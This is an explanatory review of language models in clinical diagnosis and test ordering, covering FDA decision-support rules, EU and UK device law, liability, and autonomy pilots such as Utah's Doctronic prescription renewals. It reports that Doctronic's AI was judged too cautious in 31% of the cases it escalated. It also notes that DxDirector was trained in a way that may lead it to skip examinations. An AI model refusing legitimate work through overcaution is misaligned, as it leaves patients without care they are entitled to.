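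Giving a model new suggestions without new results is riskier. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions one at a time, asking the model after each whether it wanted to switch. On one set of clinical cases, GPT-5.2 was only 2.3 points less accurate than when it saw all the options together. But when the right answer was missing and the model should have stuck with "none of the above", its success rate fell by 29.5 points. Across the 17 models, those that abandoned "none of the above" often switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. If a clinician suggests diseases one at a time, the model's agreement may therefore be weak evidence that a suggestion is right.

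Other evidence for giving models a complete summary is harder to interpret. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models were 13 to 39 points less accurate when they had to question a patient than when they read the same case as a single record. Much of that gap may come from questions the models never asked. Kimi K2.5, which had the best interactive score, obtained 14% of the information on the benchmark's checklist.

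On balance, it is better to start a new conversation when a new result arrives, with a full, corrected summary and without the model's last answer, which the software can keep separately for comparison. Continuing the old conversation is fine for a question about the answer itself, such as which guideline it relies on. The main drawback of starting again is that whoever writes the summary may leave out an old finding that has just become important, so software should compile the summary from the record and the clinician should check it.

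Asking less often also helps. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, models came close to their accuracy on the complete case when they got the question only after all the findings. If three results are due within the hour and the patient is stable, the clinician should wait for all of them before asking again.

### Signs that the updating has failed

Hsu and colleagues describe models that kept their first diagnosis despite contradictory results, jumped between unrelated diagnoses or lost track of which tests they had ordered. A clinician who did not know which model had handled each case reviewed 100 of them and judged that 35.8% of the tests ordered by o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, were redundant. For a small medical model, the share fell from 49.1% to 18.4% after training on step-by-step work-ups. Repetition is easy to spot and was also common in Ling's experiment.

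| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model recommends a test already on the list | It has lost track of the work-up | Start afresh with a complete list |
| The leading diagnosis survives a result that should count against it | The earlier answer is steering the new one | Ask again without the earlier answer, and check how common that result is in people with the disease |
| The leading diagnosis changes without a new finding | An opinion in the question, or chance variation | Repeat the question with facts only |
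| Every result raises the probability | Double counting, or a starting probability that was too low | Disregard the number |

A model can be right to keep the same leading diagnosis after a contrary result, but it should lower that diagnosis's probability. In the two-test example, the patient still has a 45% probability of disease after a negative B, which may be higher than the probability of anything else on the list. The clinician can also reread the line in the previous recommendation on what would change the advice. If that has happened and the advice is the same, the model should give an explanation that the clinician can check.

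Reassuring results deserve particular attention because a model may give them too little weight. When Zeng and Zhang altered patients' breathing measurements, strong evidence of deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by only 26. The imbalance remained after they allowed for how far each estimate could move. A model with this fault would recommend further tests for patients who are getting better.

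### When to stop asking

Software can use a stopping rule such as ACTMED's. A clinician asking by hand can stop when no available result would change the treatment. In Ling's experiment, the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis rose gradually over its first nine requests, but the next three brought no reliable gain. This result comes from one model and a simulated patient, so nine isn't a general limit. Still, a long series of requests that barely changes the differential suggests that the model has no useful questions left. The clinician should then examine the patient again or call a specialist.

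Asking again without new information is misleading if the clinician stops at the first welcome answer. If a model recommends a particular scan in 30% of runs, a clinician who wants the scan and asks up to five times has an 83% chance of getting that recommendation. The software should therefore save every answer, so that a colleague reviewing the case can also see any that didn't recommend the scan.

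## Meeting the legal requirements

In the United States, the rules for software that recommends tests or names diseases depend mainly on whether it counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and companies need its permission to sell many of them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. This exemption can cover both software that suggests diagnoses and software that suggests tests, so US law doesn't separate the two as Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues do.

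### Four conditions for the US exemption

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is FDA's current guidance on the exemption. It isn't binding, but the four conditions it explains come from the Act, and software must meet all four to qualify.

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from monitors and similar equipment.
2. It uses medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
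3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first condition allows a language model to use a radiologist's written report or a potassium level from the patient's record, but not the scan itself or the trace from a heart monitor. A series of measurements can also count as a pattern. In an example from FDA (2026), software that examines five consecutive intervals between heartbeats and flags a possible irregular rhythm is a device, even though it recommends only follow-up testing.

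This could matter for clinicians who ask a model again after each new result. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from troponin readings over 24 hours is a device, but software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests intravenous fluids can qualify for the exemption. FDA describes a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling, so a developer whose product relies on repeated results may need to ask the agency how it would treat the product.

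The third condition covers advice to nurses, pharmacists and therapists as well as physicians. It doesn't cover advice to patients or their carers.

### When the software gives only one answer

The FDA interprets "recommendations" to mean options for the clinician to consider. A list of possible tests or diagnoses qualifies, even if the software ranks it, but a specific diagnosis or directive normally does not. The agency's examples of exempt software include a program that analyses a patient's symptoms and gives the clinician a prioritised list of diagnostic tests, which is close to what ACTMED does.

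The January 2026 guidance relaxed this rule. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The policy covers software that offers a differential diagnosis and narrows it to one disease when the alternatives are highly improbable, and software that recommends one particular antibiotic. This software is still legally a device, and FDA could start enforcing the requirements without a change in the law.

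The guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate", which makes it hard to apply to language models. A model can give a single answer about any patient, even one for whom three tests would be reasonable. Developers would need a reliable way to tell those patients from the ones with only one sensible option, and a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide.

FDA's preference for lists also partly conflicts with the experiments on displaying advice, which gave some support to showing a single recommendation first. Software could display the top-ranked test prominently and keep the others one click away. This might comply with the law and follow the evidence, although none of FDA's examples describes such a layout.

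The table applies the guidance to several kinds of software for clinicians.

| What the software does | Status in the US |
|---|---|
| Ranks tests to consider, based on symptoms | Exempt, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Suggests one diagnosis because the others are highly improbable | A device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Recommends follow-up tests from a series of heartbeat intervals | A regulated device |
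| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without revealing what influenced them | A regulated device |
| Identifies a possible heart attack from an ECG report and blood tests | A regulated device |

### Whether a clinician can review a language model's reasoning

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. FDA also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data for each patient, and that it show the most relevant information first so that clinicians aren't overloaded.

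The mammogram software in the table fails this condition. Its algorithm learned from 100,000 cases, and it gives a list of options to a clinician who has time to consider them. It is still a device because the clinician can't see which information it used, whether its training data resemble the patient, or which variables influenced the result.

A general-purpose chatbot has similar gaps. Its developer may not disclose the training data, and its written reasons may not describe how it reached the answer. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency official Aneesh Deoras said that language model software may still qualify if it lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations.

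A design like Yao and colleagues', in which a model matches the patient to a guideline and ordinary software looks up the scan, probably has the best chance of meeting the legal requirements. A clinician can read the guideline and check the match. ACTMED is a harder case because, although its formula is easy to inspect, its probabilities come from a language model and the clinician can't trace them to a study. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an article from the law firm Covington, notes that FDA left open how to treat tools built on proprietary algorithms or emerging evidence.

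The condition requires that the software enable clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations, so a product could qualify even if most clinicians never open the guideline. FDA can ask for usability testing when it doubts that users can do this review, but Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations for such tests.

### Urgent decisions

Software for urgent, critical decisions doesn't qualify, because FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have enough time to review its advice. The agency also cites automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure. Covington points out that the 2022 guidance covered urgency under the third condition, on recommendations, and the new version moved it to the fourth, on independent review. As a result, urgent software can't benefit from FDA's tolerance for single answers, which excuses only a failure of the third condition.

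Alarms for sepsis or stroke are devices for this reason, as is software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. But Deoras added that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device, and that software sometimes isn't one even if the harm it warns about could occur within a day.

The example recommendation for the woman with chest pain is an uncertain case. It shows its sources, its arithmetic and the tests missing from her record, which is most of what FDA asks for. But FDA might still class the software as a device, because a clot in the lung can kill quickly. The developer could reply that the doctor has plenty of time to read a short table when the patient is stable and her oxygen is normal.

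The exemption is therefore least available in emergencies, where o1 had its largest lead over physicians. Without it, a developer can still offer the software if it meets the requirements for medical devices. That is reasonable where a mistake could kill someone before anybody notices it.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period ended on October 19. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could take months or years.

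*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging each function of a device on two axes. The first is how far the function directs or takes action, and it has four levels: information that doesn't direct action, information that does, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause.

A function's risk depends on both how independently it acts and how much harm a mistake could do, so acting alone doesn't automatically put it in the highest-risk category. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes some of the agency's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advising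 a patient whether chest pain needs an emergency visit carries high risk, even though the software only provides information.

Covington points out that the axes don't determine whether a function is a device, and that FDA hasn't explained how they relate to its three existing risk classes.

### Whether "order this scan" directs more than a list of diagnoses

On the first axis, "order this scan" is more directive than a list of diagnoses because it specifies an action. Softer wording wouldn't change that. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from another law firm, explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words such as "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive.

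A single diagnosis can be just as directive in practice. A doctor who reads "bacterial meningitis" knows to start antibiotics, whether or not the software mentions them. A diagnosis may also rank as riskier than a scan on the second axis, because a wrong one can lead directly to dangerous treatment.

The table places four outputs for a patient with chest pain on both axes. These placements are inferences from the framework, not FDA's own.

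| Output | How directive | What could follow from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Five possible diseases | Least | The doctor overlooks a disease that isn't listed |
| Three tests in order of priority | More | The patient has an unnecessary test or misses a needed one |
| "Order a CT scan of the lung arteries" | High | Radiation, an incidental finding, or a delay in finding the real cause |
| "This is a clot in the lung" | High in effect | Blood thinners for a patient whose aorta is torn |

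The framework therefore only partly supports the position. Recommending one test is more directive than listing diseases, but a wrong test will often do less harm than a wrong diagnosis. This advantage disappears if the wrong test delays surgery that the patient needed within the hour.

FDA is also considering whether the user should affect the rating. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked about patients, who may be less able to judge an answer, and about generalists using software in place of specialists. The agency also asked about conversations that become more directive as they continue. For example, a clinician might ask for a differential and, five questions later, receive an instruction to treat. Developers would have to account for the whole conversation, not just the first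 answer.

### Testing before sale and monitoring afterwards

The tests proposed in the discussion paper resemble the way doctors are assessed. Developers would first run the finished product through standard tests, then confirm its performance in realistic conditions. The FDA would not accept test results for the underlying language model alone, because instructions, sources and screen design all change how a product performs.

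Innolitics lists ten areas for the standard tests. Several match weaknesses that models have shown in experiments:

- settling on a diagnosis too early
- false confidence in uncertain answers
- different answers to the same question in different words
- mistakes with units and doses

Sending too many patients to the emergency department would count as a fault, as would sending too few.

For the second stage, a developer could test the product on past patients, run it silently alongside normal care, test it with actors playing patients, or have clinicians judge its answers in real cases. Riskier products might need a prospective study. The law firm WSGR notes that FDA might assess the clinician and the software as a team. This matters because clinicians can improve on a model's results or worsen them, depending on which advice they accept. FDA also asked whether to compare some products with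 what patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. That comparison would help the case for autonomous software in places without doctors.

After a product goes on sale, its maker could repeat the standard tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for gradual changes in performance. FDA asked whether more monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale. Innolitics, which has a commercial interest in easier approval, strongly supports this trade-off, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

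Monitoring detects some failures only after they have harmed patients. It may also miss small effects, which take very large numbers of patients to detect. Lenz writes that the FDA has endorsed a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Products built on another company's language model would still need monitoring, because that company could update the model and change the product's advice. The FDA suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. The maker of the medical product would remain responsible for showing that it is safe and effective.

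### What FDA authorized in UpDoc

UpDoc, a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is an example of how much FDA has allowed. Innolitics says FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025. The app tells patients how much insulin to take, but a clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and the response to non-emergency high or low blood sugar.

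Patients can report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" that talks to the patient and a separate "Clinical Service". The software calculates each dose from the clinician's settings. The summary doesn't specify what kind of AI handles the conversation, but Innolitics describes it as a language model. By that account, FDA cleared a conversational interface to a fixed protocol rather than an autonomous AI physician.

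FDA cleared the app as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin management system, and the summary lists no clinical studies. The company instead supplied software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. FDA also approved a plan for future changes, such as new languages and new brands of insulin. Every change must leave the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

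A fixed formula can still give the wrong dose if the software records the wrong number from the conversation, such as 150 when the patient said "one fifteen". This kind of error is much easier to test for than a flawed diagnosis, because there is one right answer and the patient can confirm it on the screen.

UpDoc's clearance shows that software can advise patients without a clinician reviewing each message if a clinician has set the limits in advance. It isn't a precedent for software that diagnoses patients or chooses tests, because UpDoc does neither.

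Sources disagree about whether UpDoc counts as a regulated use of generative AI. MedTech Dive reported after the August discussion paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both accounts could be true if the company hadn't yet launched the app, or if MedTech Dive didn't count the conversation as a regulated function. Neither MedTech Dive nor Innolitics mentions an authorized language model that diagnoses patients or selects their tests. Other kinds of AI are common in medicine. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices.

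### The European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to analyse an individual patient's data for a medical purpose. Rule 11 sets the class of software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions.

| Worst harm that the decision could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
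| Serious deterioration, or a need for surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

Choosing a test is a diagnostic decision, so software that ranks tests would be at least a Class IIa device in the EU, even if it needs no authorization in the United States. An independent organization, called a notified body, has to assess it before sale. A tool for suspected heart attacks could fall into a much higher class, whether it recommended a troponin test or made the diagnosis itself.

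The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

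These duties aren't yet in force for medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation still applies.

Article 14 supports having a clinician who can override the software, but that ability doesn't ensure good decisions. Clinicians in the first Penda study were free to ignore the advice, yet they acted on harmful advice more often than on beneficial advice. A hospital could meet the legal requirement and still get the same result.

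Data protection law is another obstacle to autonomous diagnosis. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect a person, and the limits are stricter for decisions that use health data. Those decisions usually require the patient's explicit consent or a specific law that permits them.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU rules. Much decision support software falls into Class I, where the maker declares that the product meets the requirements and no outside assessment is needed. Software that allows a "direct diagnosis" can fall into Class IIa, which requires an outside assessment. Britain therefore comes closer than the EU or the United States to regulating software that gives a diagnosis more strictly than software that recommends tests.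 This difference may not last, because the British regulator (the MHRA) has set out plans to move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

The UK has no general AI Act, but NHS standards in England require both the developer of a health IT system and the organisation using it to identify hazards and record how they control them. These duties can apply even when the software isn't a medical device. A hospital would have to consider, for example, what happens when a doctor doesn't respond to a recommendation.

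### Liability for following or refusing advice

Approval to sell software doesn't determine who pays compensation when the software contributes to an injury. In the United States, state courts handle most malpractice cases. A patient usually has to show that the clinician fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the injury. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what the clinician did, and whether that opinion is logically defensible.

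Under either test, a model's output is only part of the evidence. A clinician can't escape liability just by showing that the model recommended the treatment, and disagreeing with it isn't negligent in itself.

| | Clinician follows it | Clinician refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Little exposure | Exposed if the refusal was unreasonable and caused harm |
| Wrong advice | Exposed if a competent clinician would have noticed the error | Little exposure, if the alternative was reasonable |

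The records could encourage unnecessary testing. If a doctor refuses a recommended scan and the patient turns out to have had a clot, the patient's lawyer can produce a record of the dismissed warning. A patient is much less likely to sue over an unnecessary scan. A doctor who worries about being sued will therefore tend to accept recommended tests, even though models already recommend too many. A short note explaining the refusal would help in court and in the hospital's own reviews.

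The standard of care can also change. If most hospitals come to use these models, a doctor who never consulted one might have to explain why. For now, a claim that the doctor should have consulted one is hard to support, because results are mixed on whether models improve clinicians' decisions.

Patients, providers and device companies sent FDA hundreds of comments on the discussion paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups argued that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

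That argument is strongest for faults a clinician can't detect, such as a model update that makes the software miss a rare disease. It is weaker if the software recommends penicillin while the same screen shows the patient's penicillin allergy. The FDA can require developers to test and monitor their products, but it doesn't decide malpractice cases, so its response to the comments could settle only part of the dispute.

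The US exemption may shift responsibility towards clinicians. A developer qualifies by designing software on which the clinician doesn't primarily rely, and could cite this in its defence if the advice turned out to be wrong. One of the main arguments for having a clinician approve each step is that approval identifies an accountable person. That argument is weaker because the clinician may have had no realistic way to find the fault.

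Patients can sometimes sue the developer instead. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had gone through the FDA's most demanding review. Devices cleared by comparison with an existing product, as UpDoc was, generally don't have that protection. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so patients can sue its maker over a defect without proving negligence. The directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

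### Four tools under these rules

The table applies the rules to four possible tools. It gives the likely result for a typical product, but a product's details could change that result.

| Tool | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tests for clinicians | Exempt if it isn't for urgent decisions, uses no images or signals, and has a reviewable basis | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, often Class I |
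| Single diagnosis for clinicians | Device, but FDA tolerates it if only one diagnosis is appropriate and the other conditions are met | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, possibly Class IIa |
| Medical advice to patients | Device, though FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk products | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, with a class that depends on whether it diagnoses |
| Automatic test orders | Probably a regulated device | Device, with limits on fully automated decisions | Device, and the hospital must assess the hazards |

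The same language model could power all four tools, but their legal status depends on what the maker intends the product to do, who uses it and what happens after it produces an answer. A developer can't avoid the rules for patient advice by labelling a product "for professionals" if it plainly designed and marketed the product for the public.

Automatic orders face an extra obstacle in the United States. Federal rules require laboratories to have a request from an authorised person before they test a patient's sample, and state law determines who is authorised. That person is a licensed professional, except in a few state pilots of autonomous care. Software that drafts an order for an authorised person to sign avoids this obstacle, and the FDA's guidance exempts sets of orders that a clinician can choose from.

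A hospital could also use UpDoc's approach for routine tests. A clinician might authorise a repeat potassium test one week after a patient starts a particular drug, and another if the result is outside a set range. The software would place each order under those instructions. A language model could arrange the appointment and answer the patient's questions, but it would not decide whether the test was needed.

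## Judging whether the clinician can step back

UpDoc adjusts insulin doses only within limits a clinician set. Some researchers and companies want to widen such limits considerably, and a few want the model to run the whole diagnosis.

### The case for more autonomy

When the model is better than the clinician, requiring review can make the final answer worse. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher than clinicians working with it. The gap could grow as models improve, because clinicians will have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overturn. In the earlier joint accuracy example, the clinician had to accept about 82% of correct advice to avoid lowering the accuracy of a model that was right 90% of the time. If the model were right 98% of the time, the clinician would have to accept about 97%.

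Review also limits how many patients a service can treat. If a physician must check every case and can check 60 a day, the service can treat at most 60 patients a day per physician, however fast the model works.

If the patient could see a doctor instead, the model should do at least as well as the doctor. But some patients would otherwise get no care, and for them the probability that the model's diagnosis is right only has to exceed the treatment threshold, which was 20% in the earlier example.

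Doctronic, a US company that offers an AI health assistant, bases its case for autonomy partly on the shortage of primary care physicians. In its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company notes that all but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least part of the county. It believes its AI could handle a significant share of routine care. It cites its own study of 500 urgent care telehealth visits, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. The gap between these figures suggests that many of these patients would have received the same treatment under either diagnosis. That strengthens the case for autonomy in minor illness, but it is little evidence of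 how the AI would handle the rare patient whose cough is caused by a blood clot.

Each of these arguments has a reply. The accuracy comparisons come mostly from written cases, which leave out what a clinician could see or feel. A hospital can also keep clinician review and reduce harmful refusals by improving how it presents advice. The comparison with no care applies only to patients who would otherwise get none. A patient with no doctor nearby may have no laboratory either. A wrong "nothing serious" could also stop someone from making a long trip to a hospital that would have helped.

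### A model that directs the physician

*Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to have the model direct the diagnosis and physicians assist it. Their model, DxDirector-7B, starts from a vague complaint in the patient's own words. At each step it writes the next question and marks whether it can answer the question itself or needs a physician. Physicians examine the patient, run the tests and enter the results. The model decides when it has enough information, then gives a diagnosis with a summary of who did each step.

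The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on medical texts and 10,178 worked examples. They then had it generate several possible next steps at each point and rewarded the ones that led to the right answer. Among those, they gave a higher reward to steps that required less work from physicians.

The model was tested on 26,018 public cases, 88% of them from a collection of rare diseases. In the reported results, it was more accurate than GPT-4o, o1-preview and DeepSeek-V3 and needed less help from physicians. Another evaluation, which involved specialists, used 160 real cases from a Chinese hospital. In many departments, the model's diagnoses could replace a specialist's in 60% to 75% of cases, which leaves at least a quarter where they could not.

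The comparison favours DxDirector-7B, which was trained for this step-by-step exercise, while the other models relied on prompts. GPT-4o also simulated the physician in the large tests, reading findings from the case file. Real examinations miss signs and produce doubtful results, especially when the examiner has little training, and Xu and colleagues want to reduce the expertise physicians need.

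Rewarding the model for sparing physicians work is a more basic problem. In training, the model was not penalized for skipping an examination if it still reached the right answer, but in a clinic, skipping one can mean missing a disease that nobody suspected. A physician who only carries out requests is also less likely to keep an independent list of dangerous diseases, so nobody may notice the omission. Xu and colleagues say their record of each step would make responsibility clear. The record would help if a physician misreported a scan. If the model never requested the scan, the record would show where the process failed, but the hospital would still have to decide who was responsible.

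### Sign-off after the interview

Google has tried more cautious arrangements with AMIE, a research system in which a language model interviews patients by text chat. In a 2025 version called g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE), the model takes the patient's history but may not give the patient an individual diagnosis or advice. It writes a summary, a differential diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician edits these and decides what to tell the patient.

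Google compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who, like the model, weren't allowed to advise patients. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. The model took better histories, and the decisions made after physician review were also better. Review took less time than full consultations did in earlier research. The study probably underrated the clinicians, who don't normally work under this restriction.

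In this arrangement, the physician can easily check the summary against the conversation and correct a wrong diagnosis before the patient hears it. But if the model never asked a question, the physician would have to contact the patient to get the answer.

In a study reported in 2026, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess tried AMIE with 100 real patients, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This time the model did discuss possible diagnoses. A person watched each conversation live and never had to stop one. The patients then saw a clinician as usual, and eight weeks later the researchers checked their records for the final diagnosis. AMIE's differential had included that diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three possibilities had included it in 75%. Raters who didn't know the source judged AMIE's and the clinicians' differentials similar in quality, but found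 the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The appointment and the later record provided a check that simulated patients can't. The check wasn't fully independent, since clinicians could read AMIE's output before the visit, which may have influenced their diagnosis. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether using AMIE improved or worsened patients' outcomes.

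### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further towards removing the clinician, but for a narrower task. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Under the state's agreement, it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. A clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the AI isn't diagnosing patients on its own.

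The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the software checks a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. The pharmacist knows that an AI approved the renewal and can query it.

The agreement removes review in three phases.

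1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Later accounts describe different rules. Deseret News (2026) reported that leaving the first phase requires at least 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes. Setting a minimum for each class is better because otherwise renewals of allergy tablets could qualify the software to renew blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that only 10% of cases are checked in the second phase.

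Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97% of the renewal recommendations.

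Doctronic has publicly cited the 97% as the rate at which its AI agrees with human doctors. This figure is generous because the second opinion could only raise it, even though a second physician might have objected to some of the renewals that the first one accepted. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the agreement had them review the AI's decision instead of making their own first, so automation bias may have influenced them.

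In 31% of the requests that the AI passed to a physician on clinical grounds, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious. The state said that overcaution was welcome in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would change the software the physicians had assessed, so their earlier agreement would no longer be good evidence about the changed version.

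The escalations also limit how much physician time the final phase would save. If the AI still escalated 28% of requests, physicians would decide 280 of every 1,000 requests and check 36 to 72 of the 720 renewals the AI approved. A physician who can handle 60 cases a day could then cover 170 to 190 requests a day, about three times as many as under full review. Without escalations, checking a 5% to 10% sample would let the physician cover 10 to 20 times as many.

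The pilot's more recent figures are less impressive. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing data that journalists obtained, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. Some of the other requests may have failed the identity check or been abandoned, rather than needing a doctor. Among the reviewed renewals, 13 raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If the physicians reviewed only the completed renewals, those 13 were more than 2% of the renewals reviewed.

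The main medical objection is that the software has too little information about the patient. Some of the drugs, including levothyroxine for the thyroid, require regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Asking patients will identify those who know they missed a test, but not those who were never told about an abnormal result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) responds by comparing the pilot with ordinary renewals, which doctors also often approve on limited information. That is the right comparison, but it requires error rates for both the pilot and ordinary renewals.

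In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension, warning that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal. About three months in, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefit yet.

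The agreement weakens one of the usual arguments for involving a clinician, that it makes someone accountable for the prescription. Each renewal can carry the name of a physician who relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient, and the state has agreed not to discipline that physician for doing so. The company has malpractice insurance and patients keep their legal remedies, although Nonalgorithmic reports that the terms of service cap damages and require arbitration.

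Utah is already widening the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies with pilots, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk but warns of scope creep. Good results with prescription renewals would be weak evidence for a tool that has to diagnose skin conditions, because a renewal starts from a decision a clinician has already made.

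### Screening for one eye disease

The FDA has already authorized software that makes a diagnostic decision with no clinician reviewing it. IDx-DR, authorized in 2018, looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. It isn't a language model. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes with a particular camera. The software either rejects the images as too poor or gives one of two answers: see an eye specialist, or come back for another test in 12 months.

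Before authorization, the developer tested the software at ten primary care sites. Experts graded more detailed photographs and scans of the same patients, regardless of the software's result. The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (87.4%) and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%).

The software still missed 25 people, so its authorization didn't depend on near-perfect accuracy. The disease usually progresses slowly, and a patient it misses should have another test a year later. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which is safe. The question is also narrow enough that experts can establish the right answer for everyone in a trial.

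A language model that accepts any complaint has none of these advantages. It could name any of thousands of diseases, some of which kill within hours, and no single examination can show which answer was right. A hospital could regain some of the advantages by delegating one narrow decision at a time, such as whether a patient with a simple urinary infection needs a urine culture.

### With no clinician between model and patient

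Millions of people already ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms. A model's accuracy on written cases is a poor guide to how well it helps them. In an experiment at the University of Oxford, 1,298 people read medical scenarios, named the likely condition and decided where to seek help, some with the help of a language model. The models, which are now old, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when the researchers gave them the full text. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the conversation.

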